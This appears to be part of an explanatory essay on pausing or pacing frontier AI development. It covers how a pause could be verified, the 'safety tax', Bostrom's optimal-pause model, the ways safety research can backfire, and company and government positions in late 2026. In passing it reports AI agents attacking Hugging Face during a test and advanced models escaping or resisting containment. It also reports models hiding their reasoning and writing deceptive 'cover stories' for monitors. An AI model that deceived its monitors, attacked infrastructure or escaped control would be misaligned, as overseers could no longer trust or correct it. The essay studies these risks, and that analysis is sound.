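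Checking that others comply with an agreement is an unsolved problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, also says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. But inspectors may not know about every data centre, and they can't detect a better algorithm that a researcher has worked out on paper. AI could also advance in a sudden jump after a pause. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, developers would resume with more than six times as much.

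Better inspections can make an agreement possible even if they miss some violations. Suppose a country would gain ten units if a secret project succeeded and lose five if inspectors found it. On average, the country would gain by cheating as long as the chance of discovery was below two-thirds. Research that raised this chance from 50% to 70% would remove the reason to cheat, although three in ten secret projects would still escape notice. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

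### When safety needs the most investment

A short delay does the most good when AI is hardest to keep safe. The share of effort that developers must spend on safety, which some researchers call the safety tax, probably changes as AI improves. It may be fairly low for AI about as capable as a person, because such a system would struggle to gain power and people could still overpower it. It may be low again for a mature superintelligence, because by then researchers should have found, with AI's help, designs that are safe without constant supervision.

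The most dangerous stage will probably come when AI is somewhat more capable than people. It can then do enormous harm, and people will have had little time to learn how to control it. AI may also be doing most of the research on making AI more capable before it can do most of the research on making it safe.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safety requires 10% of all effort when AI is at human level, 60% in the middle stage and 20% later, and that companies can devote at most 30% because of competition. They can then manage the early and late stages without an agreement, but before the middle stage they would have to negotiate one that lets all of them devote more effort to safety or go more slowly. Early AI could help, for example by speeding up safety research or making it easier for rivals to reach agreement.

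Nobody has measured this curve, and a new kind of AI could make old safety methods useless and raise the cost again. Still, the curve gives a reason not to use up political support for a pause too early. Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause can backfire, since people who pause too soon and see no benefit may refuse to pause later. A pause could also push work into secret military projects, or become permanent and deny people the benefits of AI.

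Bostrom advises moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about 1.3 years.

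However, in the model, the AI catastrophe happens at launch, which implies that developers can study the system safely until then. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a stronger system might escape while researchers were still studying it. In that case, a pause just before deployment would come too late. Developers would need to secure their test environments, and perhaps slow down, before training the stronger system.

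### Can safety research make things worse?

Safety research could do harm if it made AI arrive sooner, since better supervision also produces more capable models. Amodei admits a related problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Being ahead of its rivals gives Anthropic more influence over them, but he writes that it "also accelerates the field".

He replies that Anthropic's example makes the whole industry safer. He says many recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies, he reports, then become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

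Safety research that speeds up AI may do enough harm to matter. Suppose, as in the worked example, that each year of safety research halves the risk. A safety method that brings AI forward by six months also removes six months of that research, leaving the risk about 41% higher. The method must therefore cut the remaining risk by about 29% to offset that increase. Research on detecting secret training runs is much less likely to speed up AI than research on making models more obedient, so this objection is a reason to choose projects carefully, not to stop them all.

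Research can also give false reassurance. Suppose 30% of new models are dangerous, and a test passes 95% of the safe ones but also 70% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has a 24% chance of being dangerous. If a company releases that model because it passed, but would have held it back without a test, the research has misled the company. Monitoring models' written reasoning may already give false reassurance. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

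Companies also decide what the public learns from their research. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Partly for this reason, he wants outside evaluators inside each company, and so does Apollo Research. Without tests or reports, though, people would know even less about the dangers. Research into readable reasoning exposed many of the failures of 2026, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk after studying its own incidents. So safety research does not always reassure, but a company that publishes a good test result should also say how often a dangerous model would pass the same test.

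### The dispute in late 2026

By autumn the heads of the leading companies were proposing ways to slow down, which would have been surprising a year earlier. Amodei published a three-step plan in September. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

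Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators of this kind. In November Amodei proposed a law that would also set speed limits, to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls stopping AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this last belief more than he argues for it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that belief, so a slower pace would not satisfy them.

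OpenAI's leaders have also called for limits on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Companies could all calculate it in the same way. But a limit on perplexity alone would miss some dangerous progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting in the world without improving its predictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

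Many of their employees are more worried. Mills reported for Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The companies have struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say what share of staff agree with them, so the article is better evidence of a serious internal dispute than of which side is right.

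OpenAI answered that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Staff at both companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is consistent with the incidents of the summer. Internal use would also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company was doing with its best AI.

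Governments have said more about restraining AI than they have done. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, but asked for practical solutions. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit what either country may build. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes other continuing pressures to develop AI faster.

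*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He warned against a delay by the United States alone. Nobody yet knows how to verify such a freeze, so for now his condition rules out a pause even if alignment research falls far behind.
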